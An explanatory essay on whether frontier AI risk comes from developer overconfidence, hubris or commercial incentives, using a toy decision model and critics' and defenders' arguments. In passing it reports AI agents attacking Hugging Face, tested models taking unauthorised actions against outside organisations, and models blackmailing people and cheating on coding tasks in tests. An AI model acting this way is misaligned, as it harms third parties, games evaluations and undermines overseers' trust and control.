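# Overconfidence, hubris and incentives as explanations of risk in frontier AI development

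## What do explanations by overconfidence, hubris and incentives each claim?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Much of the argument about them concerns superintelligence, which a petition against building it describes as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" (quoted in CBS News, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). Nobody has built such a system, though Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has written that "superintelligence is arriving" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in September 2026 that researchers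 have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

Critics give two kinds of explanation for why a company would keep building AI that its own staff cannot reliably align. Some say developers misjudge the danger or their ability to control it. Others say money and competition reward developers for taking the risk, even those who judge it correctly.

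Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, gave a different explanation for each company when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. At OpenAI, he wrote, "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic, he wrote, people understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him as also calling it a "hubristic gamble" to accept this race. This is one person's testimony, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic. But it shows how easily the explanations can be mixed together, and why it helps to define each one before asking which is true.

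### Three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence is confidence higher than the evidence or the person's record warrants. It is different from optimism, as the reference entry *Overconfidence* points out. Judging whether someone is overconfident requires a benchmark, because a person who sounds very sure may also usually be right. For forecasts, the usual benchmark is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance to each of a hundred events is well calibrated if about ninety of them happen.

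In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy distinguished three things that researchers had been calling "overconfidence":

- Overestimation is thinking one's ability, performance, level of control or chance of success better than it is. A student who believes she got five quiz questions right, when she got three, has overestimated her score.
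- Overplacement is rating oneself too high against other people.
- Overprecision is giving too narrow a range of uncertainty. Researchers typically ask for a number, such as the length of the Nile, and for a range that the person is 90% sure contains it. The ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

All three kinds of overconfidence can occur in AI development. A company overestimates itself if it expects its alignment methods to work when they would fail. It overplaces itself if it wrongly believes it is more careful than its rivals. It is overprecise if it puts the chance of disaster at 1 to 3 per cent when the evidence would support anything from a fraction of a per cent to 30 per cent.

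These errors need not occur together, and overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy's explanation does not require vanity. After a task, people have imperfect information about how they did and worse information about how others did, so they rely partly on what they expected beforehand. Suppose a student expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz that turns out to be hard, and she gets 2. If she gives equal weight to her expectation and to an accurate gut feeling, she will guess 3.5 for herself. Because she knows less about everyone else, she gives her expectation more weight and guesses, say, 4.4 for them. She has overestimated her score and also concluded that she did worse than the others. On an easy quiz, she would underestimate her score and conclude that she did better than the others. In Moore and Healy's experiment, prior expectations affected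 estimates of others' scores more, consistent with this explanation. Each extra point that participants had expected beforehand raised their estimate of their own score by 0.08 points and their estimate of another participant's score by 0.28.

A more recent example is *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of how well people recognise AI-generated video, which found overconfidence on one measure but not another. On average, participants underestimated their share of correct answers by only 0.6 percentage points, but they overestimated their rank within the sample by about 13 percentile points.

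Critics often accuse AI companies of two of these forms of overconfidence at once, saying that the companies overrate their ability to control the technology and that each believes it is the safest developer. Aligning a superintelligence is presumably hard, and the quiz research suggests that on hard tasks people tend to overrate their own performance but underrate themselves relative to others. A critic who alleges both errors therefore needs separate evidence for each. The research also does not support a general presumption that people underestimate the risk of disaster. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people overestimated small risks, such as dying in the coming year, while still believing themselves safer than their peers. It is doubtful how far these findings apply to companies. Moore and Healy call their data illustrative and say that their theory does not cover motivational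 effects on confidence, which could be large for people whose careers and fortunes are tied to a project.

### "Overconfident" or just mistaken?

A standing objection to explanations by overconfidence is that people often say "overconfident" when they mean "wrong". If a developer puts the risk of disaster at 2% and a critic puts it at 15%, the critic may be right, but that alone doesn't show that the developer tends to be surer than the record warrants. Some of the errors that critics allege even look like too little confidence. A developer may feel too unsure about how future systems will behave to plan for them, and so decide to wait and see. A critic can think this is a bad mistake, but it would be odd to call it overconfidence. If everyone in the industry became somewhat less sure of everything, their decisions about safety might barely change.

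Collins, in a chapter also titled *Overconfidence*, argues that stories of how overconfidence ruined someone rarely rest on an assessment made before the ruin. They also use evidence of one form of overconfidence to support claims about another. For example, the fact that most drivers think they are better than average does not show that a chief executive overestimated the returns to a merger.

The objection seems correct, but it is compatible with a weaker version of the belief explanation, because an estimate that is too low can lead a company into danger whether it came from a habit of excessive certainty or from one bad argument. The stronger version, which blames the habit, now needs more evidence than single outcomes can provide. If the true risk of a project is 15%, a developer who said 2% will see no disaster 85% of the time and may feel vindicated. Calibration can be judged only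 over many forecasts, so the developers' record on smaller, checkable judgements matters.

### What hubris adds

The University of Surrey's *Hubris project* defines hubris as excessive self-confidence and pride, together with contempt for the advice and criticism of others, and traces it to leaders becoming intoxicated by power and success. Some medical writers describe a "hubris syndrome", an acquired personality disorder whose signs, according to Hektoen International, include messianic zeal and a feeling of omnipotence. Nobody could diagnose an executive with such a disorder from press interviews. This section uses hubris more narrowly to mean overconfidence joined to pride or a claimed right to decide, so that the person dismisses warnings and limits.

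So defined, hubris differs from ordinary overconfidence in two ways. First, someone who has merely overestimated her chances should revise her estimate when a test fails or a colleague objects, whereas a hubristic leader explains the failure away or removes the colleague. Second, hubris involves taking a risk without the standing to take it. Coxon objected to a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", and the objection would keep some of its force even if the company had the odds exactly right, because the people who bear the risk never agreed to it. A critic can therefore make this part of the charge without knowing the true risk. Explaining conduct by hubris still requires evidence of dismissed warnings, though, because building something dangerous is not by itself a sign of pride.

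### The incentive account

On the incentive account, developers take excessive risks because they stand to gain from it, even when they judge the risk correctly. One reason is that much of the harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than those who cause it, as when factory smoke drifts over the neighbours. A company that causes a catastrophe can lose its whole value, and its owners can lose their stake and, in the worst case, their lives, but these losses are a small part of the total harm. The potential gains are also very large. In September 2026 Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion.

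The other reason is race dynamics, the pressure to cut safety because a rival may otherwise build the technology first. A developer that slows down alone gives up its gain and, if a rival carries on, may not make the world any safer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own and ask governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Marks likewise named commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as the reasons companies keep building. Coxon's version was partly a prediction. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed this reading of the criticism and said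 that Coxon was "calling out the dynamic of the industry as a whole", as Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* reported. An executive has an obvious reason to prefer this reading, since it blames no one in particular. The reading may still be true, and formal race models show that the mechanism is at least coherent.

### A decision model

A small model shows how the explanations fit together. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers estimate nothing about any real company. Let

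- q be the developer's own estimate of the probability that its project ends in disaster,
- B be the gain if the project goes well,
- L be the loss if it ends in disaster.

Staying out is worth zero. The developer then goes ahead if (1 − q) × B is greater than q × L, which rearranges to

q < B / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the highest risk that the developer will accept. Suppose the developer stands to gain 10 and lose 30, so its threshold is 10/40, or 25%. Society would gain 40, because users share in the benefits, and lose 1,000, because a disaster would also harm people with no stake in the company. Its threshold is therefore 40/1,040, or about 3.8%. If the true risk is 15%, it is below the developer's threshold but above society's, so the project should not go ahead.

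Now suppose the developer believes the risk is 2%. Correcting its belief, its payoffs, both or neither gives four cases. In each case, the expected value is the one the developer would calculate from its own estimate of the risk.

| Estimated risk | Payoffs that the developer weighs | Threshold | Expected value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | private | 25% | +9.2 | goes ahead |
| 15% | private | 25% | +4.0 | goes ahead |
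| 2% | social | 3.8% | +19.2 | goes ahead |
| 15% | social | 3.8% | −116 | stops |

The developer in the first row is wrong about the danger and stands to profit from the project. Correcting only the belief makes the project less attractive, but the developer still goes ahead because 15% is below 25%. Correcting only the payoffs, for instance by making the developer answer for everyone's losses, doesn't stop it either. Because 2% is below 3.8%, the developer goes ahead, sincerely believing that the project benefits the world. The project stops only if both the belief and the payoffs are corrected.

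The middle rows, taken as starting points, are the pure cases. A developer that estimates 15% and weighs private payoffs has only an incentive problem. It already estimates the risk correctly, so better forecasts or franker warnings would not change its decision. If a developer instead estimates 2% and weighs social payoffs, the failure is purely one of belief. Its motives are good, but it underestimates the risk and approves a project worth −116 at the true risk.

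Among other simplifications, the model assumes a single developer. If there are several, the one with the lowest estimate may decide for all (the unilateralist's curse). A developer convinced that a rival will cause the same disaster anyway may also count only part of L as the result of its own choice. Cutting L from 30 to 15, for example, raises the private threshold from 25% to 40%.

Overprecision also has no effect on the decision, because the rule uses only one number for the risk. It matters once the developer can pay for more testing before deciding, because the value of testing depends on how sure the developer is of its estimate. If the developer with social payoffs estimates the risk at 2% and is sure that it lies between 1% and 3%, no test result could push the estimate past 3.8%, and testing looks like a waste of money. If its 2% is instead an average over a nine-in-ten chance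 that the risk is 0.5% and a one-in-ten chance that it is 15.5%, a test that told the two apart would be worth about 12 units, more than half the expected value of the project.

### Changing beliefs or changing payoffs

The model suggests a test for any company decision that critics object to. If changing only the company's beliefs about the danger would change its conduct, but changing only the payoffs would not, that points to a belief failure. The reverse points to an incentive failure.

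Two other results are easy to misread. In the first row of the table, the answer to both questions is no. Someone who tried the two corrections one at a time would conclude that neither belief nor incentive mattered, when each was enough by itself to keep the project going. In other cases, either correction alone would stop the project. If the private loss is 70 instead of 30, the private threshold falls to 12.5%. A developer that estimates the risk at 10% goes ahead, but it would stop if it learned that the risk was 15%, or if it kept its estimate and weighed social payoffs. Each side in the argument could then show that its own remedy works and claim to have found the cause.

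Insiders' statements imply different explanations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". If he is right, a change of belief should by itself do much to slow the race. Marks's remarks suggest otherwise, since he said that employees are more concerned the more senior they are, and that the companies build anyway.

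Nobody can rerun a company's decision with one factor changed, so the test relies on occasions when beliefs changed but incentives did not, or the reverse. Occasions when only one of them changed are rare. Nolan reported that after AI models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions against outside organisations in 2026, both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated. The companies learned something about the danger from the incidents, but the public scrutiny that followed also gave them a stronger incentive to pause.

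Beliefs about rivals should be classified by whether they are accurate. Coxon describes Anthropic's people as going ahead because they think others would do it worse, and this belief also determines what they expect to gain or lose by holding back. If the rivals really are less careful and would go ahead, the company is responding to its situation and the case belongs to the incentive account. If the company overrates its own care, or wrongly assumes that the others would never stop, the apparent pressure from a race is at least partly overplacement or plain error.

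## Why do critics say that AI developers are hubristic?

Critics who call AI developers arrogant disagree about what the developers have got wrong. Some say developers underrate the danger of superintelligence, while others say they are fooling themselves in thinking they can build it. Pope Leo XIV has made a moral objection that depends on neither claim.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, hold an extreme form of the first view. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence trained with anything like current methods would kill every human. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the book's online supplement, they offer an explanation of why anyone would build something that would kill its builders too.

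### Yudkowsky and Soares on why developers build

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a cynical explanation of why people build AI that they believe is dangerous. An OpenAI researcher may expect superintelligence to kill everyone and still think that resigning would barely change the odds, because OpenAI would continue without her and Google would continue without OpenAI. If she stays, she earns a six- or seven-figure salary and may end up on the winning team. When everyone reasons like this, they bring about a disaster that none of them wants. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this describes some people, and they quote Elon Musk, who once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons and later founded an AI company because "you can either be a spectator or a participant".

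Researchers now say that if they stop, China will get there first, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not think this is the main reason most labs behave as they do. They say that nobody gave that reason when OpenAI began, and that someone who sincerely believed it would at least raise the idea of a treaty. This is suggestive, but a company's reasons for staying in a field can differ from its reasons for entering it.

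Some critics argue that AI engineers could harm themselves through recklessness or delusion, as gifted people sometimes have. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol, got lead poisoning from the substance he insisted was safe. Isaac Newton made himself ill with mercury during decades of alchemy.

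The examples show that self-interest is an unreliable protection. They cannot show how often inventors misjudge danger, because Yudkowsky and Soares picked people who came to harm and left out those who worked safely. The cases also differ. Valier may have known that rockets explode and accepted the risk, while Midgley's career was tied to leaded petrol, which fits the incentive explanation.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that Midgley said lead was safe, whereas several heads of AI companies say their product might kill everyone, so plain denial can't fully explain the developers' behaviour. A few people in the field seem not to regard human extinction as much of a loss. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has called it "kind of arrogant"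 to think that the human form should last for ever. Such people need not be misjudging the risk or seeking private gain, because they may simply not mind the outcome. But Yudkowsky and Soares think it much more common for developers to regard extinction as bad and still fail to treat the threat as an emergency.

#### Getting used to the risk

One reason critics give is that developers have become used to high estimates of catastrophic risk. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who casually discuss such estimates at work have lost any sense of how abnormal the numbers are. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 per cent. Engineers generally design bridges so that the chance of serious structural failure over fifty years is below 1 in 100,000. Even Amodei's lower figure is ten thousand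 times that limit.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AI researchers mostly guess their risk figures, whereas bridge engineers calculate theirs from measurements. But they reply that a guess can be too low as easily as too high, and that it is hardly reassuring if developers can only guess. A bigger problem with the comparison is that engineers can meet a stricter bridge standard with more steel and concrete, whereas nobody knows how to get the risk from superintelligence down to 1 in 100,000, short of not building it. Amodei might also say that others would build it anyway. The comparison shows that AI companies tolerate a level of risk that other engineers would refuse, but it doesn't by itself explain why.

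Yudkowsky and Soares give a better example in a footnote. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, anaesthetists lost between 1 and 10 patients per 10,000, and the rate hardly changed for more than two decades. They cut it about a hundredfold in the 1980s by adopting a simple set of monitoring standards. The footnote quotes Hyman and Silver, who argue that anaesthetists already had enough information but had grown used to a rate that looked good by the standards of health care, and treated each death as a tragedy that nobody could have prevented.

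The anaesthetists knew their death rate, so they were not overconfident about it, but they accepted a higher rate than they should have. An AI developer could make the same mistake even if it estimated the danger accurately and was not especially greedy. Someone who wanted to change that developer's conduct would have to challenge its standard of acceptable risk.

#### Optimism and favourite solutions

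The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go more smoothly than similar projects have gone. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses engineers' letters about specific faults in the plan, and puts the chance of trouble at 20 per cent "at worst". They say that nobody should believe this number and that AI executives' estimates deserve no more trust. They add that start-up founders tend to be optimists in the first place. The classic evidence for the planning fallacy concerns deadlines and budgets, so it gives good reason to expect alignment work to take longer than planned, but weaker support for any particular probability of disaster.

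Attachment to a favourite idea can make the optimism worse. Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes in two fields, kept promoting huge doses of vitamin C as a cure for cancer and heart disease despite contrary evidence. Napoleon planned his invasion of Russia for nearly two years, but the plan only worked if the Russians fought a decisive battle before his thirty days of supplies ran out. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI executives are similarly attached to some high-level vision of how alignment will turn out to be easy, and that none can spell out a plan that deals with the known technical difficulties. If true, this would be strong evidence of overconfidence, but the supplement doesn't examine any company's published plans to establish it, and refers readers to a chapter of the book for the visions themselves. Another of their examples, Thomas Edison, seems out of place, because he paid an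 engineer to electrocute dogs to discredit a competitor's alternating current, which looks more like commercial rivalry than honest attachment to a bad idea.

#### Beliefs that people state but do not feel

Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many developers do not believe their own warnings "in a deep way". What people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen can differ. Before Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, he remarked that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". Yudkowsky and Soares see no grief or horror in this remark, an absence they describe with the economist Bryan Caplan's term "missing mood". They guess that in 2015 such talk made people sound visionary and helped them attract funding, and that people could talk this way without picturing the deaths of their friends.

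This part of the argument is openly speculative, and it risks explaining too much, because it treats developers who deny the danger as deluded and those who admit it as not really feeling it. The explanation is useful only if it predicts how a developer who did feel the danger would act. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, such a person would show alarm, or at least bring up a treaty. By September 2026, people at the labs were publicly asking for restraint. Coxon's remark that many at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" the stakes fits quite well with the idea that developers can admit the danger without feeling it, but his account of Anthropic fits it badly. If people at Anthropic feel the danger and build anyway, race dynamics explain more of their conduct than Yudkowsky and Soares allowed.

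They end by doubting that all these explanations are needed. They write that building AI brings money, status and the promise of power now, while the harm comes later, for complicated reasons that are easy to find an excuse not to believe. On this view, the rewards also give developers a motive to believe that all will be well.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe ordinary human error with unusually bad consequences, and deny that AI is different because it has "especially reckless people at the helm". This is not quite a charge of hubris, if hubris requires pride. A journalist in The Spectator, who interviewed Soares for his piece, writes of "giant egos" in Silicon Valley who believe they are the only people who can control superintelligence. That would be overplacement combined with pride. But he introduces the idea with "no doubt", so he is giving his opinion of these people rather than reporting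 anything they have said.

### Failing to recognise danger, and racing

Blaming error need not mean dismissing competition. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, put the two at different points in the same chain of causes. Their starting point is prepotent AI, meaning AI that would transform the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did and that humans could not collectively stop once someone had deployed it. They ask how anyone might come to deploy a prepotent system that humanity would not survive, and they sort the possibilities by a series of questions:

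1. Did no single team have primary responsibility for the system? If so, the cause is uncoordinated development.
2. If one team did, did it fail to see that the system was or would become prepotent? This is unrecognised prepotence.
3. If it saw that, did it fail to see that the system was or would become misaligned? This is unrecognised misalignment.
4. If it saw both, did the deployment happen without its permission, through an accident or a theft, for example? This is involuntary deployment.
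5. Otherwise the team let it happen, out of indifference, malice or confusion.

Critch and Krueger place unsafe races outside this list, among the social conditions that make the listed failures more likely. Two teams in a race may both know that alignment is hard and still move resources from safety to capability to win. Each is then more likely to miss that its system is prepotent or misaligned. If the result is a disaster, an investigator might correctly find both that the team had misjudged its system and that competition had left it no time to check.

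A team need not be overconfident to build a system in the third category. Critch and Krueger ask a yes-or-no question, whether the team recognised the misalignment, but real teams have degrees of belief. A developer might correctly put the risk at 15%, go ahead because the private rewards are large, and be unlucky. It did not know this system was misaligned, so the case arguably counts as unrecognised misalignment even though the developer judged the odds correctly. Systems in the first category can also arise without overconfidence. One group might run an AI system that lacks some key ability, and another might publish an algorithm that supplies it. Each may have local reasons to continue, much as countries keep emitting carbon.

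In 2018, Critch drafted a list of cognitive biases for the same report to explain why a team might fail to recognise what it had built. A prospective co-author asked him to remove it, fearing that AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science, and Critch published it separately years later. Because many findings in psychology had failed to replicate, he chose ones that he thought had held up.

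Critch lists two biases that could lead a team to overlook prepotence. One is the illusion of control, an unduly high expectation of personal success, which Presson and Benassi examined in a 1996 meta-analysis of 53 experiments. He considers this bias especially relevant because prepotence means a loss of human control. The other is scope insensitivity, in which people's intuitive judgements don't adjust enough when a problem becomes ten or a thousand times larger.

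He thinks both can also hide misalignment, and he adds three more that can do so:

- Escalation of commitment is the habit of putting more into a failing course of action, which researchers have found in software teams. A team with a powerful but hard-to-align system might keep working on the same design when it should switch to a safer one.
- The mere-exposure effect is a growing liking for whatever one sees often. Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis covered 208 experiments. Developers who work with a system every day may come to feel that it is safe.
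- Optimism bias is the belief that one is less at risk than one's peers, for instance of cancer or divorce. Developers might think their own system safer than other people's, or think that it could harm others but never themselves.

The list gives reasons to distrust a team that relies on its intuitions about safety. It is less useful as evidence that AI developers are overconfident, because Critch has no measurements of these biases in AI developers and infers their effect from other settings. Some of these inferences are tenuous. For example, people can like a familiar thing without estimating its risk to be low. Critch acknowledges that scope insensitivity can make estimates too high as well as too low, but he concentrates on underestimates because he sees no sign that exaggerated fear is holding AI development back.

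### *Magnifica Humanitas* and the Tower of Babel

The best-known moral version of the charge comes from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, published as the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Leo opens with a choice, quoted in OSV News' *'Magnifica Humanitas'*, "to construct a new Tower of Babel" or to build a city where God and humanity live together. In Genesis, the people of Babel try to build a tower that reaches the heavens, and God scatters them and divides their languages.

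Commentators call Pope Leo's comparison of AI development to the Tower of Babel a warning against hubris. Anadolu's *Inside Pope Leo’s AI warning and the Vatican’s challenge to Big Tech* describes the tower as collapsing under "ambition, power and hubris". Mint's *Pope Leo warns Silicon Valley is building new Tower of Babel* describes the hubris as believing that human-made systems can replace moral and spiritual truths. Both descriptions are in the journalists' words rather than the pope's.

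Leo's definition of what he calls the "Babel syndrome" is different. It lists "the idolatry of profit that sacrifices the weak", then a uniformity that erases differences, and then the pretence that "a single language -- even a digital one -- can translate everything", even the mystery of the person, into data and performance. The first item concerns what people value and whom they are willing to harm for it, so it is at least as close to the incentive account as to hubris. The pretence is closer to overconfidence, although it concerns what data can capture about a human being, not whether engineers can control a machine. When Leo writes of presumption, he quotes Benedict XVI, who thought that people today mistakenly believe they owe their lives and their society only to themselves. Benedict was judging a whole culture, so it is hard to read his remark as a diagnosis of a few executives.

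In the encyclical, Leo comes closest to accusing AI developers of hubris when he discusses who should make decisions about AI. Making AI more moral, he argues, will not suffice if only a handful of people decide what counts as moral. He asks for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". Like Coxon's objection to a private company launching a gamble, Leo's objection does not depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, so it is not evidence that developers' estimates are wrong. His main concerns, including unemployment, surveillance, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power, can also arise from AI that does exactly what its owners want.

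Anadolu reported that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, stood beside the pope at the encyclical's launch. That doesn't look like contempt for critics, although appearing at the Vatican commits a company to very little. The encyclical contrasts Babel with Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem. Writing from a biblical scholar's point of view, Chopra-McGowan (2026) argues in *What ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ misunderstood about The Tower of Babel, Nehemiah and A.I.* that the biblical traditions don't fit such a neat opposition. If she is right, the contrast is a poor shorthand for good and bad ways of building, but Leo's objection to a few people making the decisions doesn't depend on it.

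### The sceptics' charge

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks AI developers are wrong to believe they are building superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes that nobody knows how to create it or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger "won't be nearly enough". The labs expect their models to work out the rest by programming better versions of themselves. Newport regards this as an old Silicon Valley idea that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

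Newport thinks developers are wrong to believe that humanity's fate depends on their winning a race, and that this belief makes them care less about the damage they do on the way. His example is an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI experiment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Newport, OpenAI took an ordinary technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released many agents into a poorly secured environment, because it was desperate to progress on a hacking test that it saw as a step towards superintelligence. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one avoids crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest.

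In the decision model from the previous section, this is a mistake about the prize. A developer that stood to gain 10 and lose 30 would accept a risk of up to 25%. If it wrongly believed that success was worth 90, it would accept up to 75%, even though its view of the danger had not changed.

Newport also considers a financial motive. OpenAI was interested in selling shares to the public, and a good result on the test might have helped. He puts more weight on ideology because of what sources connected to the companies have told him, but he doesn't name them or say what they told him, so readers have little to go on besides his judgement. The two motives would also be hard to tell apart here, since a company that believed in superintelligence and one that wanted to impress investors would both want the high score.

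An essay in Prospect in October 2026 argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations most people cannot understand, and have done it so well that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". On this reading, even the companies' warnings about AI are a kind of boast, since they imply that AI is dangerous because its makers are so exceptional. The linguist Emily Bender complains in the essay that the news treats insiders credulously as experts and puts critics in the "sceptics box". The essay also calls artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that many companies say they are pursuing, an arbitrary and "scientifically meaningless" bundle of skills.

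This may be fair criticism of the term, but it does not settle how dangerous the systems are. Critch and Krueger argue that AI could threaten humanity's survival without being superintelligent or even fully general, if it had the right capabilities. A machine with no empathy and a poor grasp of ordinary life could still be very good at breaking into computers. The Prospect essay's historical argument is stronger. In the 1950s, when the field began, some researchers expected machines to have human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, and that machine was built only for chess.

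### What each charge needs to prove

The two charges concern errors about different things, so they can't simply be added together as evidence that developers are arrogant. An overall estimate of the risk from superintelligence is the chance that someone builds it in a given period multiplied by the chance of disaster if they do. The numbers below are invented to show how views can differ.

| View | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of disaster if they do | Overall risk |
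|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 80% | 15% | 12% |
| Critic who says developers underrate the danger | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| Sceptic about superintelligence | 1% | 15% | 0.15% |
| Someone who accepts both criticisms | 1% | 95% | 0.95% |

The first critic thinks the developer's 12% is far too low, and the sceptic thinks it is far too high. Someone who accepts both criticisms also thinks it is too high, despite believing that superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal. A critic therefore has to say which of the two probabilities is wrong and why, not just show that a developer's overall estimate is wrong.

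The relevant evidence for the sceptics' view is what AI models can do. One reader replied to Newport that the best models had gone from under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive puzzles, to solving it completely within the year. A gain near that size would make it harder to justify Newport's confidence that "many, many key technical innovations" are still missing, although solving puzzles is a long way from superintelligence.

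None of this would show that developers underrate the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares need evidence about control for that, such as whether alignment methods keep working as systems become more capable and whether developers' past safety assurances have held up. Fast progress in capability makes their scenario more urgent, but it doesn't make a superintelligence more likely to be hostile. The Hugging Face attack is relevant to both arguments because it suggests that a leading company misjudged its precautions. But it isn't enough to choose between them, because Newport can treat it as negligence with ordinary software, while Yudkowsky and Soares can treat it as a small preview of something worse.

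### Is the case for doom unfalsifiable?

Defenders of AI development can also accuse their critics of overconfidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and they begin by noting that critics say the company's work will destroy the world.

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables instead of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that training gives AI systems alien drives that only resemble helpfulness, and that good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence to the contrary, because developers trained them to behave well. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could doubt anyone in this way. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but without specific evidence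 the idea is not worth taking seriously. They also call the theory closer to theology than to science, because it makes predictions only about future superintelligences, and none about the systems that come before them, so it cannot be tested.

Barnett and colleagues also dispute the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do offer, which includes models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or produced antisemitic rants. They say these failings are rare and recognisably human, not alien. They also reject the book's analogy with evolution, arguing that natural selection shapes a brain only indirectly, through a genome that holds none of what the animal learns in its lifetime. Training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, so what developers train for should be a much better guide to what they get.

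The most important argument is about whether developers can learn by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers have one chance, because alignment methods tested on weak systems must work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line between weak and dangerous systems. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in a similar middle range, where people can notice problems and fix them. OpenAI's models became much more controllable in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

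If that is right, developers have a good reason for their confidence, and the charge that they underrate the danger is much weaker. But only the argument about trial and error supports this conclusion. The complaint about unfalsifiability does not make anyone safer, because a theory that nobody can test may still be true, and a developer who is sure it is false has no better access to the evidence than anyone else. The claim that a model's failings are human is not very reassuring either, because a very powerful system with the opinions of a human fanatic would be dangerous. The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is evidence, but those systems could not effectively resist correction, and the dispute is about systems that can.

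The reply also does not rebut the sceptics' charge. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to become powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances, so Newport would presumably count them among the believers.

Some critics object that developers are going ahead with work that they themselves believe could be catastrophic. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The objection would hold even if the true figure were close to zero. A driver who believes that his brakes have a one-in-ten chance of failing, and still takes a bus full of children down a mountain, has behaved badly even if the brakes turn out to be fine. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* makes a similar criticism. Its author,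 Newport, thinks that the companies cannot build superintelligence, but he is appalled that people who think they can would go ahead.

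## What do developers say they believe about the danger?

Several people who run AI companies have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which states in one sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But someone could sign that whether they put the risk at one in a thousand or one in two. To tell whether developers underrate the danger, critics need something closer to a p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

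### Company leaders

Sam Altman's best-known remarks do not give a clear estimate of the danger. In 2015 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, which implies a chance above 50%, but he followed this with a quip about great companies, so it is hard to take him literally. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* reports that he said in a 2023 interview that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". That describes how bad the outcome could be, not how likely it is, so the two remarks don't show whether he had become more or less worried.

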